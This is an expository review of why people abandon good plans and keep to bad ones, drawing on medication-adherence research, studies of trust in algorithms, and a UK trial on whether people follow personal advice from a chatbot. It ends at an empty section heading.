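# Following AI advice over time: why people abandon good plans and keep to bad ones

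## What it means to follow advice over time

Much advice works only if people keep acting on it. A doctor prescribes a blood-pressure tablet to be taken every morning for years, a physiotherapist sets twelve weeks of exercises, and a financial adviser suggests saving part of each month's pay. People now also get such plans from AI systems, including chatbots that draw up study timetables and apps that set diets. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science have studied whether people start their plans, how much they carry out, when they stop, and whether stopping was a mistake. This research is largely split into separate literatures that use different terms.

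A course of action, or plan, is a series of recommended steps whose benefit depends on carrying out many of them over time. Someone who asks an AI system for a single piece of advice, such as which of two roads to take, acts once and soon finds out whether the answer was any good. Someone who accepts a training plan has to decide at every session whether to continue, and the discomfort or sacrifice usually comes before the benefit. Their legs may ache in the first week, months before they get fitter. A saver gives up spending now for money decades away. A person taking blood-pressure tablets may notice only the side effects, because they can't tell when the tablets have prevented a stroke.

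In the early weeks, a good plan and a useless one can feel exactly alike, because both take effort and money without visible results. A person who quits on that evidence will sometimes commit the error of abandonment, which means stopping a course before its end when continuing would have been better. A person who resolves to ignore it will sometimes commit the error of overfollowing, which means keeping to a course after the available evidence favours changing or stopping it.

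In the viewpoint article *From Prediction to Interaction*, Gavai and Heringa (2026) argue that developers have built most health AI around single predictions or recommendations, while preventive health depends on behaviour that people sustain for months or years. They blame this mismatch for the high dropout from digital health programmes. The mismatch can hardly be the whole explanation, because people also give up treatments that human doctors prescribe, and did so long before health apps existed.

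### Adherence and its phases

Medicine has the longest experience of the problem, and its main term is adherence. The World Health Organization's *Adherence to long-term therapies* (Sabaté, 2003) gives the usual definition of adherence as the extent to which a person's behaviour "corresponds with agreed recommendations from a health care provider". That behaviour includes diet and lifestyle changes as well as taking medicine. Experts at a meeting two years earlier had started with a simpler definition, the extent to which the patient follows medical instructions, but objected to two of the words. They thought "medical" was too narrow for the range of things that people with chronic illness have to do, and that "instructions" implied a patient who passively receives orders.

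The word "agreed" separates adherence from the older term compliance, but it also makes adherence harder to measure. Vrijens, De Geest and colleagues (2012), in *A new taxonomy for describing and defining adherence to medications*, pointed out that a researcher who takes the definition literally needs one measure of whether behaviour matches the recommendation, another of whether patient and provider agreed, and a way to combine them. Sabaté conceded that most of the studies under review did not make clear whether patients had agreed to the recommendations. Software probably makes agreement even harder to establish. A person who taps "accept" on a long plan may not have read past the first week, in which case departing from the plan later doesn't break a real agreement.

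Vrijens and colleagues were trying to clear up a muddle. In 146 papers they found more than ten terms for the way people take medicine, often with differing meanings. Their proposal splits adherence into phases:

- Initiation is the moment when the patient takes the first dose.
- Implementation is how far the patient's actual dosing matches the prescribed regimen, from the first dose to the last.
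- Discontinuation is the moment when the patient stops, for whatever reason. Persistence is the length of time between initiation and the last dose before that moment.

All of this carries over from doses to exercise sessions, study hours or monthly deposits.

Vrijens and colleagues compared the electronic dosing records of three patients, which show why the phases should be kept apart. Each patient took 75% of the prescribed twice-daily doses over three months. One started late and then took the medicine reliably, another started on time but missed single doses and runs of doses throughout, and the third took nearly every dose until quitting early. A count of leftover tablets after three months would be the same for all three, though a doctor would want a different conversation with each. The phases also can't be summarised in a single number, because they are measured differently. Starting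 and stopping are events, so researchers analyse them as waiting times, whereas implementation is a running comparison between the doses prescribed and the doses taken.

The same results can produce very different adherence figures. Suppose an app offers a 36-session exercise plan to 100 people. Of these, 80 do the first session and 48 are still training when the plan ends. While they are active, people do 75% of their scheduled sessions. The company can accurately report "adherence" of 80% (the share who started), 48% (the share who lasted) or 75% (the share of sessions that active users completed). The 75% figure deserves the most suspicion because it excludes people once they quit.

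One solution is to choose a day and state who is counted. *Longitudinal analysis of safety and medication adherence of patients*, a study of people taking the multiple sclerosis drug fingolimod, measures implementation on a given day among only the patients still on treatment, and adherence on that day among everyone who entered the programme. At a session near the end of the exercise plan, 36 of the 48 remaining people (75%) turn up. They are 45% of the 80 who started and 36% of the 100 who received the offer. Over the whole plan, the group completes 42% of its 3,600 scheduled sessions if the 32 dropouts lasted nine sessions on average, and 54% if they lasted 27.

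Anyone trying to improve adherence needs to know in which phase most nonadherence occurs. Among Danish patients with type 2 diabetes, *Long-term patterns of adherence to medication therapy* found that failure to start contributed more to overall nonadherence than either missed doses or early stopping. Reminders to patients already taking the medicine would not have helped those who never started.

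Studies can use the same adherence terms to mean different things. *Demographic and socioeconomic determinants of adherence in digital patient-reported outcomes* applied the three phases to quarterly online health questionnaires, but counted patients as having reached implementation once they had completed a single questionnaire, which would be closer to initiation under the 2012 definitions. Sabaté noted that researchers widely use thresholds for "good" and "bad" adherence without supporting evidence, since the effect of a treatment tends to vary continuously with the dose. There is also no gold standard for measuring adherence. Patients who admit to missing doses tend to describe their behaviour accurately, but those who deny it do not, and tablet counts usually overestimate adherence.

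### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that an adviser's recommendations will serve them well. Reliance is acting on the advice, whatever the person believes about the adviser. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, treats trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Measuring trust with a questionnaire is easier than observing behaviour for months, but it would be an adequate substitute only if trust reliably produced reliance.

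Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation and found that the average correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low, so more trusting people did not necessarily depend on the machine more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

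People can also rely on an adviser they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students thought teaching assistants more credible than AI but avoided asking them, for fear of being a nuisance or looking incompetent. They used AI even though they thought it error-prone. One called it "terrible at math" but also the only option when stuck at 2 a.m. Eight interviews cannot establish how common this is, and the students' habits were self-reported, not observed. Still, it is plausible that privacy and round-the-clock access can lead people to rely on an adviser they don't trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise cites earlier research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.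 People can also trust an adviser without following the advice, as when a patient believes the doctor but doesn't take the prescribed tablets.

Some evidence does link trust to following advice. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a moderate correlation (r = 0.425) between trust in the AI system and following its recommendations, with trust accounting for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But it also found negative correlations within the separate explanation groups, which makes the pooled figure hard to interpret. Trust probably matters somewhat, but it is a poor measure of behaviour. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge AI financial advice, supports measuring the two separately and, where possible, observing whether users accept, reject or verify what they are told.

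Trust in advice and reliance on it have more time to diverge over a long plan. A saver may lose trust in an app in March but leave the automatic transfer running until December. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of earlier studies, found that when reported trust fell, reliance did not consistently change to match. There is little direct evidence on long plans, however. Raees and Papangelis observe that most experiments measure each interaction by itself and that few follow reliance as it develops. In 20 of the 22 studies they examined, the participants were novices, often doing tasks in which they had no real stake.

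### How much weight people give to advice

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good human advice, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) credits a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues with first documenting it.

Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when the same advice comes from a person. Pal and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for uncritical over-reliance. Under the broader definition, the extra weight is an error only when the advice isn't good enough to justify it.

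Experimenters put a number on this by asking people for an estimate, showing them some advice, and letting them revise. The weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Say someone intends to save $200 a month, an AI system recommends $400, and the person settles on $260. The weight on advice is (260 − 200) ÷ (400 − 200) = 0.30. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. In early experiments of this type, *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people tended to weight their own opinion more than the adviser's.

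Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several earlier experiments and found that the weights individuals give to advice cluster at 0, at 1, and somewhere in between. A group average of 0.30 could come from ten people who each move three tenths of the way towards the advice, or from three who adopt it fully and seven who do not move at all. The difference matters a lot for a plan that cannot be split, such as a course of antibiotics.

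The measure also records only an intention on the day of the advice, such as the saver's 0.30. Somebody with a weight of 1.0 may have stopped paying in by the second month.

### Good plans, bad plans

Reliance is calibrated when a person follows good advice but not bad advice. In the most familiar scheme Raees and Papangelis describe, over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Extending that scheme from one decision to a whole course of advice gives four outcomes.

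| | The person continues | The person stops early |
|---|---|---|
| **Good plan** | Calibrated reliance: the late benefits have time to arrive | Abandonment: the person has paid the early costs and loses the later benefits |
| **Bad plan** | Overfollowing: the costs or harm go on mounting | Calibrated reliance: the person limits the loss |

A good plan is one that is good for the person following it, judged on the evidence available at the time. Losing money in a bad year does not by itself make a savings plan bad. A good plan can also become a bad one. If a runner injures a knee in week ten and keeps to the training timetable, calibrated reliance has become overfollowing, even though the runner's behavior is the same.

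An adherence figure covers only the columns of this table, so someone who finishes every plan they begin, including the bad ones, gets a perfect score. Raees and Papangelis report a similar complaint about experiments on single decisions. When a user agrees with correct advice, the researcher often cannot tell whether the user recognised it as correct or would have agreed with any advice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite field studies in which departing from advice sometimes hurt results and sometimes improved them. Merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which lowered profitability by 5.77% on average. But overriding raised profitability for products in their growth stage, where the tool probably had little sales history. Warehouse workers at Alibaba fitted some orders into smaller boxes than the algorithm recommended, because the algorithm didn't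 account for items that fold or compress. In their own mathematical model, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a person by an adherence level, θ, which is the probability that the person follows the recommendation at any one step. Otherwise, the person does what they did before. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet look for the advice that works best for a given θ, and say they do not aim to raise adherence for its own sake.

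The choice of goal matters because a reminder can raise adherence and still leave people worse off. Suppose 100 people are on plans, 80 of them good and 20 bad, and a reminder raises the share who continue from 50% to 70% regardless of the plan's quality. Sixteen more people stay on good plans and four more stay on bad ones. If finishing a bad plan does more than four times as much harm as finishing a good one does good, the reminder has made the group worse off. That is unlikely with a stretching routine but quite possible with an unsuitable medicine or a concentrated investment.

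Gavai and Heringa add a different objection, which applies even when the plan is good. People tend to keep up a behaviour better after outside support ends if they were pursuing goals they endorse than if they were responding to prompts and rewards. In Gavai and Heringa's view, a system fails on its own terms if it raises adherence by shifting people's motivation from their own goals to prompts and rewards. They suggest checking whether the behaviour lasts as the prompts taper off.

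## Why patients stop taking prescribed medicine

The most widely quoted figure in this field is that adherence to treatment averages about 50% among people with chronic illness in developed countries. Sabaté gave it in the World Health Organization's 2003 report, citing a 1978 paper on blood-pressure treatment and a 2001 review of ways to help patients follow prescriptions. Sabaté assumed that adherence was worse in poorer countries, which fits the figures for blood-pressure treatment: 51% of patients adhered in the United States, 43% in China and 27% in the Gambia.

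Other reviews cite much higher figures. Highton, Funnell and colleagues (2025), in *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes*, cite both the 50% figure and a meta-analysis of 328 studies that found 79% medication adherence. *Adherence with Drug Therapy in Pregnancy* cites an average of 75.2% across 569 studies of medical treatment. Part of the gap may come from how researchers calculate adherence. If every patient at a clinic takes 75% of their tablets, a researcher who averages the doses will report 75% adherence, while one who counts the patients above the customary 80% cut-off will report zero.

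*Medication nonadherence* (2025), a review of the two decades since Sabaté's report, gives the newest estimates, with separate figures for each phase of adherence. About a fifth of patients never start their treatment, and 30–50% of those who start do not take it as prescribed. So out of 100 people with a new prescription, 40 to 56 start the medicine and take it as prescribed, and some of them may later quit. For some medical conditions, 80–100% of patients quit over long follow-up periods.

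People can take nearly every dose of a medicine until they stop altogether. In one study in that review, lung cancer patients took an estimated 98% of their doses at the start of treatment, yet nearly half had stopped after about two months. Some may have had a good reason, such as a drug that was no longer working. Figures for how many patients stop rarely separate those who had a good reason from those who didn't.

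Estimates of how many patients stop depend on what counts as stopping. *Beyond efficacy* covers 125,474 American adults who started a GLP-1 drug, the class of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes semaglutide. Within a year, 64.8% of those without diabetes had stopped, but over a third of those who stopped and had weight records available started again within a year. Researchers have to decide how long a gap between refills counts as stopping. In a study described in *Persistence in GLP-1–Based Therapy Among Adults with Obesity and Type 2 Diabetes*, changing that cutoff alone raised the share of patients counted as still taking the drug after a year from 32.8% to 51.0%.

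### Refills, electronic monitors and self-reports

*Medication Adherence Measurement in Chronic Diseases* (Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao, 2025) reviewed 314 recent studies and found that 72% measured adherence with questionnaires, 22% with pharmacy records, and only 6% with electronic monitors, such as pill bottles that record the time of each opening. A few studies used several methods on the same patients, and the results could differ widely. In one group of people with asthma or chronic lung disease, refill records showed that 97.8% had medicine available on at least 80% of days, but electronic monitoring of their inhalers showed that only 42.7% had used at least 80% of their doses. Based on their own reports, 48% were adherent.

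Refill records show that a patient collected the medicine, but not whether they took it. Electronic bottles give better evidence, although someone can open one without swallowing a tablet. Self-reports depend on patients remembering accurately and answering honestly. Among patients taking a prescribed omega-3 medicine, 89.0% counted as adherent when clinic staff asked them, compared with 34.4% by electronic monitoring.

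Self-reports can also show lower adherence than electronic monitors. In another study of people with asthma, 70% counted as adherent by electronic monitor but only 38% by questionnaire. Across all the studies that Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao reviewed, average adherence was about 70% by electronic monitoring, 60% by refills and 54% by self-report. They attribute the lower self-report figures mainly to strict and inconsistent cutoffs for adherence on the questionnaires, rather than to patients understating how well they do. The averages come from different patients and use different definitions of adherence, so comparisons within a single group are better evidence.

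Researchers disagree about how much self-reports overstate adherence. Highton and colleagues put the overstatement at only 10–20% compared with objective methods. *Accuracy and concordance of measurement methods to assess non-adherence after renal transplantation* found that kidney recipients' self-reports agreed moderately to highly with electronic monitoring, and concluded that the two were equally accurate. But people might take their medicine more reliably when they know an electronic bottle is recording them. *Does Electronic Monitoring Influence Adherence to Medication?* tested this by randomly assigning 226 adults with diabetes to electronic containers or standard packaging. After eight weeks, the electronic group scored 0.4 points higher on an adherence questionnaire that runs from 5 to 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

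### Forgetting and deciding

In *Understanding Patients' Adherence-Related Beliefs about Medicines Prescribed for Long-Term Conditions*, Horne, Chapman and colleagues (2013) distinguish two kinds of nonadherence. It is unintentional when patients want to follow the treatment but lack the capacity or resources, perhaps because they forget, misunderstand the instructions or cannot afford the medicine. It is intentional when they decide not to follow the recommendation.

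"Unintentional" is a slightly odd word for some of these cases, because Horne and colleagues' definition includes patients who knowingly stop taking a drug they can no longer afford. *Beyond efficacy* reports a study of the charts of 288 randomly chosen patients who had stopped semaglutide or a similar drug, tirzepatide. Cost or insurance coverage was the reason in 47.6% of cases, and stomach or bowel side effects in 14.6%. The line between intentional and unintentional stopping is also hard to draw in practice, since a person who says a drug is too expensive may mean that they cannot pay, or that they don't think it is worth the price.

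These proportions come from one expensive class of drugs, so they don't establish a general split between the two kinds. Money matters elsewhere too. The meta-analysis *Medication non-adherence and its associated factors among heart failure patients in Africa* found that patients without health insurance had about five times the odds of nonadherence.

The remedy depends on why a patient misses doses or stops. A reminder or a routine may help someone who forgets. In a month-long study cited in *Medication nonadherence*, people on twice-daily diabetes tablets missed fewer morning doses than evening ones, possibly because they could attach the morning tablet to a fixed habit, like making coffee. A reminder doesn't help a patient who can't afford the drug, and it may only irritate one who has concluded that the drug is making them ill. Side effects seem especially likely to lead people to stop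 when nobody has warned them, as another study in the same review found.

### Weighing need against harm

According to the necessity–concerns framework, the leading explanation of intentional nonadherence, patients weigh how much they think they need a medicine against the harm they fear from it. They often do this implicitly, and their judgment may differ from the doctor's. A person with high blood pressure may feel well, see little need for a tablet, and worry about becoming dependent on it.

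Horne and colleagues pooled 94 studies, with 25,072 patients, that had used the same questionnaire to measure how strongly patients believed they needed their treatment and how concerned they were about it. They report that the odds of adherence rose by a factor of 1.74 with each standard deviation of stronger belief in the need for treatment, and halved with each standard deviation of greater concern. If half of patients with average beliefs adhere, these figures imply that about 64% of those whose sense of need is one standard deviation higher do, and about a third of those whose concerns are one standard deviation higher.

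The figure for concerns probably overstates their link with adherence. Most of the studies relied on patients' own reports, and worried patients may be more willing to admit missing doses. In the minority that used objective measures, the odds ratio for concerns was 0.73, which in the same example would mean 42% adhering instead of 34%. The odds ratio for need did not weaken under objective measures (1.82), although its margin of error was wide.

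Also, about four in five of the studies measured beliefs and adherence at the same time, so some patients may have stopped taking their tablets first and only later come to believe they never needed them. But the studies that followed patients over time found associations of similar size, so after-the-fact justification is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

*Integrated Psychological–Behavioral Predictive Model Using Explainable Machine Learning* found that people taking psychiatric medicines tended to score better on a broad adherence questionnaire if they believed more strongly that they needed treatment. But when the researchers used only the two questions about behaviour, the correlation was just 0.13, and it was no longer significant once they allowed for other psychological factors. Some adherence questionnaires ask about attitudes as well as actions, so part of the link between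 beliefs and adherence scores may reflect patients' attitudes rather than whether they take their medicine.

The framework still helps explain behaviour that looks careless. A patient who stops taking a drug because it seems pointless and unpleasant has made a judgement. The patient is sometimes right, and although the judgement may be poor, a doctor can respond to it with evidence about the risk or by changing the drug.

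### Trust in the clinician

Trust in health professionals is only weakly related to patients' self-reported health behaviour, which is surprising if patients who cannot judge a medicine for themselves rely on their trust in the prescriber. *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017) pooled 47 studies with 34,817 participants. It found a correlation of 0.14 between trust and this behaviour, which includes taking medicine but also attending screening and living healthily.

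A correlation of 0.14 means that trust statistically accounts for about 2% of the variation in adherence (0.14 squared), with the rest due to everything else, including measurement error. The 2% figure makes trust seem a little less important than it is. If half of all patients adhere, the same correlation would mean that 57% of the more trusting half adhere, compared with 43% of the less trusting half. A doctor would care about that difference but could not use it to predict what any one patient will do.

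It is also unclear how much of the correlation is cause and effect. Only four of the 47 studies reported measuring trust before the outcome. Trust correlated strongly with patients' satisfaction (0.57) but had almost no correlation with objective outcomes such as blood pressure or blood sugar (−0.02). One would expect this pattern if patients who are pleased with their doctor tend to answer every question favourably.

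Trust in the provider may improve adherence partly by affecting the beliefs in the necessity–concerns framework. *Relational Attributes Associated with Treatment Adherence*, a review, found eleven studies linking this trust to better adherence. It reports that trust led patients to believe they needed their medicine and to keep taking it despite side effects. Continuing is good when the medicine is worth the side effects, but trust also leads patients to overfollow when it isn't.

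Clinicians can be trained to communicate better, so researchers can test the effect in trials. *Examining the relationship between healthcare practitioners' communication and patient adherence to treatment* pooled five randomised trials and estimated that better communication raised medication adherence by 0.53 standard deviations. That would be a useful gain, but the confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 1.11, so the true effect could be nothing or very large. Results varied widely between the trials, and the review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. Two surveys in the same review found correlations of 0.41 and 0.54 between communication and overall adherence. Such surveys cannot show whether good communication improves adherence or whether cooperative patients get on better with their doctors.

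### The healthy adherer effect

The Coronary Drug Project was a large trial of drugs to prevent heart disease. One of them, clofibrate, made little difference to survival. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* gives five-year mortality as 20.0% on clofibrate and 20.9% on placebo. But about a third of the patients in each group had taken less than 80% of their capsules, so it was reasonable to wonder whether the drug had worked for those who took it. The obvious check was to look separately at those who had taken at least 80%.

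An analysis published in 1980 showed why that check fails. Patients who took their placebo faithfully also survived more often than those who didn't, and adjusting for many known risk factors did not remove the difference. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* puts the gap at 10.9 percentage points after five years. Because the capsules contained no active drug, the gap must have come mostly from differences between the people who took them and those who didn't.

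This is called the healthy adherer effect, and it has appeared in more than one trial. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes a study of women on placebo in which those who took less than 80% of their tablets had 1.56 times the risk of death and twice the risk of hip fracture of those who took more. Another study found that people who adhered to placebo had fewer motor vehicle and workplace accidents. In a pooled analysis cited by *Medication nonadherence*, the odds of death with good adherence were 0.55 times those with poor adherence among patients on a real medicine, and 0.56 times among patients on placebo.

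Several things could produce the effect. People who take their tablets reliably may also exercise, drive carefully and keep their appointments. People who are getting sicker may find it harder to keep to any routine, including taking their tablets. In *Adherence to cardioprotective medications and mortality among patients with diabetes*, 6.7% of adherent patients died during follow-up, compared with 12.1% of nonadherent patients, but the adherent group had less heart failure and kidney disease at the start.

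Better statistical methods can remove much of the distortion when researchers have recorded the necessary data. A 2016 re-analysis of the Coronary Drug Project cut the placebo gap from 10.9 points to 2.5, with a confidence interval that includes zero. This required adjusting for changes in patients' health during the trial as well as their health at the start, and few ordinary databases hold that much detail.

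The effect is a reason to be wary of many striking claims about adherence. When Highton and colleagues list the consequences of nonadherence in diabetes, they cite a study of about 630,000 American veterans in which the least adherent fifth died at ten or more times the rate of the most adherent fifth. No diabetes medicine is likely to cut deaths by nine tenths, so much of that difference probably reflects who was well enough and organised enough to keep refilling a prescription.

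The outcomes of people who stick to a plan therefore do not show that the plan worked. Imagine that a company offers a worthless sleep programme to 1,000 people. Of the 600 who finish, 10% sleep badly at the end, compared with 25% of the 400 who drop out. The company could advertise this difference as a benefit of the programme. But 160 of the 1,000 sleep badly overall, and if the same number sleep badly among 1,000 similar people who were never offered the programme, it made no difference. A fair test randomly decides who is offered the plan, then compares everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't.

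Taking an effective medicine still matters. People who start GLP-1 drugs in ordinary care get a much smaller fall in blood sugar than people in trials, and an analysis cited by Highton and colleagues attributes about three quarters of the difference to lower adherence. Randomised trials had already shown that the drug in that analysis works.

### From doctors to AI advisers

The healthy adherer effect applies equally to AI advice because it arises from comparing people who keep going with people who quit. An app's figures for users who complete its programme can be misleading for this reason. The same measurement problems apply too. Ticking "done" is a self-report, and opening the app each morning no more proves that a user followed the advice than collecting a prescription proves that a patient took the medicine.

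People probably also weigh need against concern when the advice comes from an AI system, since that judgment doesn't depend on the adviser being human. Someone following an AI system's diet still has to decide whether they need it and whether it is harming them. But the odds ratios come from studies of prescribed medicines, and there is no good reason to expect the same numbers for diets or study plans.

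The findings on trust are harder to apply to AI advisers. The studies Birkhäuer and colleagues analysed measured trust in health professionals, and about half used a questionnaire designed for physicians. A doctor can examine the patient, may have known them for years, and holds a licence that a regulator can take away. An AI adviser has no licence and usually knows only what the user types or a connected device records. It may store earlier conversations, but that is a poor substitute for a lasting relationship. If people trust it less for these reasons, their adherence might not fall by much, since trust in doctors is only weakly correlated with adherence.

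The missing examination could matter more for the quality of the plan. A doctor who listens to a patient's chest may find a reason not to recommend hard exercise, while an AI system that has only the patient's description may recommend it anyway.

An AI adviser's clearest advantage is that it is always available. Patients often notice an unexpected side effect at home, days or weeks before their next appointment, and many decide on their own whether to take the next dose. An AI system can tell them right away that the nausea usually passes, or that they should call a doctor before stopping a medicine that is dangerous to quit suddenly. But it can also reassure someone who ought to stop taking the medicine, and a person who has already decided to quit can keep rephrasing the question until they get the answer they want.

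## Whether people act on AI advice in the first place

People have to start a plan before they can abandon it or keep to it too long. Pharmacy records can show whether a patient collected a new prescription, but nobody keeps similar records of whether people start a diet or study timetable that a chatbot suggested. The evidence on whether people act on AI advice comes instead from experiments in which they revise an estimate after seeing advice, and from a few larger studies of conversations with chatbots.

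### Preferring a person or a machine

In an experiment reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people followed advice more closely if they believed an algorithm had produced it than if they believed other people had. Psychologists had assumed for decades that people distrust formulas, a belief the paper traces largely to anecdotes about experts who refused to accept that a simple statistical model could beat their judgement. The experiment tested ordinary people instead. 202 participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. Some were told that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged earlier guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way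 from their first guess to the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm than to people when they forecast the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the matchmaking result, and on average the researchers expected participants to give the algorithm less weight than people.

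This appreciation had limits. When participants chose whose estimate would decide their bonus, 88% preferred the algorithm's to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. A group of 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who had the same algorithmic advice. Even people who favoured the algorithm used it too little. In one experiment, participants learned that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates. They would have done best to adopt its answer, but on average they moved only about a third of the way towards it. None of these participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake, and seeing one can change people's reactions considerably.

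These tasks are also very different from starting a plan, since revising a guess about a stranger's weight takes no effort. The adviser can be different too. When Logg and colleagues asked people what an algorithm was, the most common answer was some kind of mathematical calculation, which is a different sort of adviser from a chatbot that discusses someone's marriage.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people favoured AI over humans when they thought it more capable and saw no need for personal tailoring (d = 0.27, where d is the difference in standard deviations). When either condition was missing, they favoured humans, and by a larger margin (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan lists forecasting a product's sales and estimating when a painting was made among the tasks for which people prefer AI. People probably want a diet or career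 plan tailored to them, so on this theory they would be somewhat reluctant to take up the long plans that AI systems now offer. The meta-analysis also found that appreciation of AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour.

Another meta-analysis, which the American Marketing Association summarises in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found a similar gap between judging advice and taking it. People who only evaluated advice rated AI and human advice about equally, but those who had to decide whether to follow it preferred human advice. For example, people rated AI-written health plans as highly as human-written ones but were more likely to adopt a plan that a person had recommended. The preference for humans was weaker when the matter had little personal relevance.

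Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). With a difference of that size, a person reacting to a human would respond more favourably than a person reacting to an AI system about 56% of the time. They argue that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing fast, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *From Tools to Agents*, with 287 results from over 119,000 people, also found a small reluctance that is decreasing. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, concludes that neither simple aversion nor simple appreciation fits the evidence.

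Whether the adviser is a machine therefore seems to matter less than older research suggested. But we cannot tell how many people would act on either adviser's advice just from knowing which adviser they prefer.

### The AI Security Institute trial

The largest direct test of whether people act on AI advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults in July 2025. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about their situation, and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024. Two to three weeks later, about 95% came back and reported whether they had followed the advice.

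The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine versions of the chatbot. Eight discussed the participant's problem and differed in whether their instructions stressed safety, asked for specific, actionable advice, and included personal information about the participant. The ninth was a control that chatted with participants about a hobby or interest. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution.

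Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructions to be specific or to stress safety made no reliable difference. People who had discussed health were about eight percentage points more likely to report following advice than those who had discussed careers. Younger people, religious believers, experienced chatbot users, people who found the advice surprising and those whose chatbot flattered them more were also more likely to report following it.

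Luettgau and colleagues also used an AI model to grade the stakes of each conversation's main piece of advice, accounting for how consequential the recommended action was, how hard it would be to undo, and how long it would take. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% of people followed the advice. Among people whose problem was of "very high" severity, 62% followed it. Few people were in the highest grades, though, and the researchers left seven people with very-high-stakes advice off their chart because the groups were too small.

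Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences, and they find this worrying. It is less worrying than it sounds, because someone with a serious problem should follow sound advice. Following advice equally often whatever the stakes would be alarming if the advice got worse as the stakes rose, but the trial found no sign that harmful replies were more common in high-stakes conversations. It is also unlikely that many people changed careers within three weeks, so some who said they had followed advice to do so may only have updated a CV.

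### What counts as following

The 75.6% figure is based on what participants reported about themselves. Patients sometimes report much better adherence than electronic monitors record. Participants in the trial were answering the same researchers who had arranged the advice, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that some may have said what they thought the researchers expected. Results can be very different when researchers record choices directly. In the pension experiment *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), people barely moved towards the AI's recommendation.

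The control group gives another reason for caution. Nobody had instructed its chatbot to give advice, yet three in five people said they had followed some. A keen board-game player who tries a new game after hearing about it from a chatbot might have tried it anyway. Some of the people with problems would presumably also have gone to bed earlier or called their sister without a chatbot's suggestion. The two groups' rates differ by 16 percentage points, but this is not the effect of receiving advice, because both groups received some, and on different subjects. To measure that effect, researchers would have to recommend a particular action to half of a group of similar people and count how many in each half took it.

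The number of suggestions matters too, because Luettgau and colleagues analysed following as a single yes or no for the whole conversation. If people have a 30% chance of acting on any one suggestion, independently of the others, someone who receives two suggestions has a 51% chance of acting on at least one, and someone who receives four has a 76% chance. GPT-4o gave advice more often in the problem conversations than in the hobby ones, so part of the gap between the groups could reflect the larger number of suggestions. Among people who had discussed a problem, those who received denser advice were somewhat more likely to follow it, but the researchers did not vary density deliberately, so they cannot say that it was the cause.

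Most importantly, participants in the trial reported only once whether they had followed the advice. A person who tried a breathing exercise on one evening and a person who did it every night could both truthfully say yes. In the terms used for medicines, a yes is evidence of initiation at most, not of implementation or persistence. The closest medical comparison is the four-fifths of patients who start a new prescription, many of whom later take it irregularly or quit. If people treat AI advice the same way, a large majority could start a plan and only a minority finish it.

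The trial also cannot show whether people turn down bad advice. A second AI model checked every reply before the participant saw it, and the chatbot had to rewrite any that were flagged as harmful, though a reply that passed could still be useless. This safeguard can hardly have changed the overall rate of following, because a review after the study found that only 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful. Without the safeguard, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. But it removed the cases that could have shown whether people reject harmful advice, and 22 people would have been too few to tell anyway. The low rate of harm also depends on a disputed standard, because the licensed professionals who graded the checker's training examples had only slight to fair agreement about how harmful a reply was.

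The trial by Luettgau and colleagues could not have detected algorithm aversion, because no participant received advice from a person. The researchers suggest that their results show no sign of it, but if a human adviser had persuaded 85% of participants, the AI's 75.6% would count as aversion under the usual definition.

### Whether the advice helped

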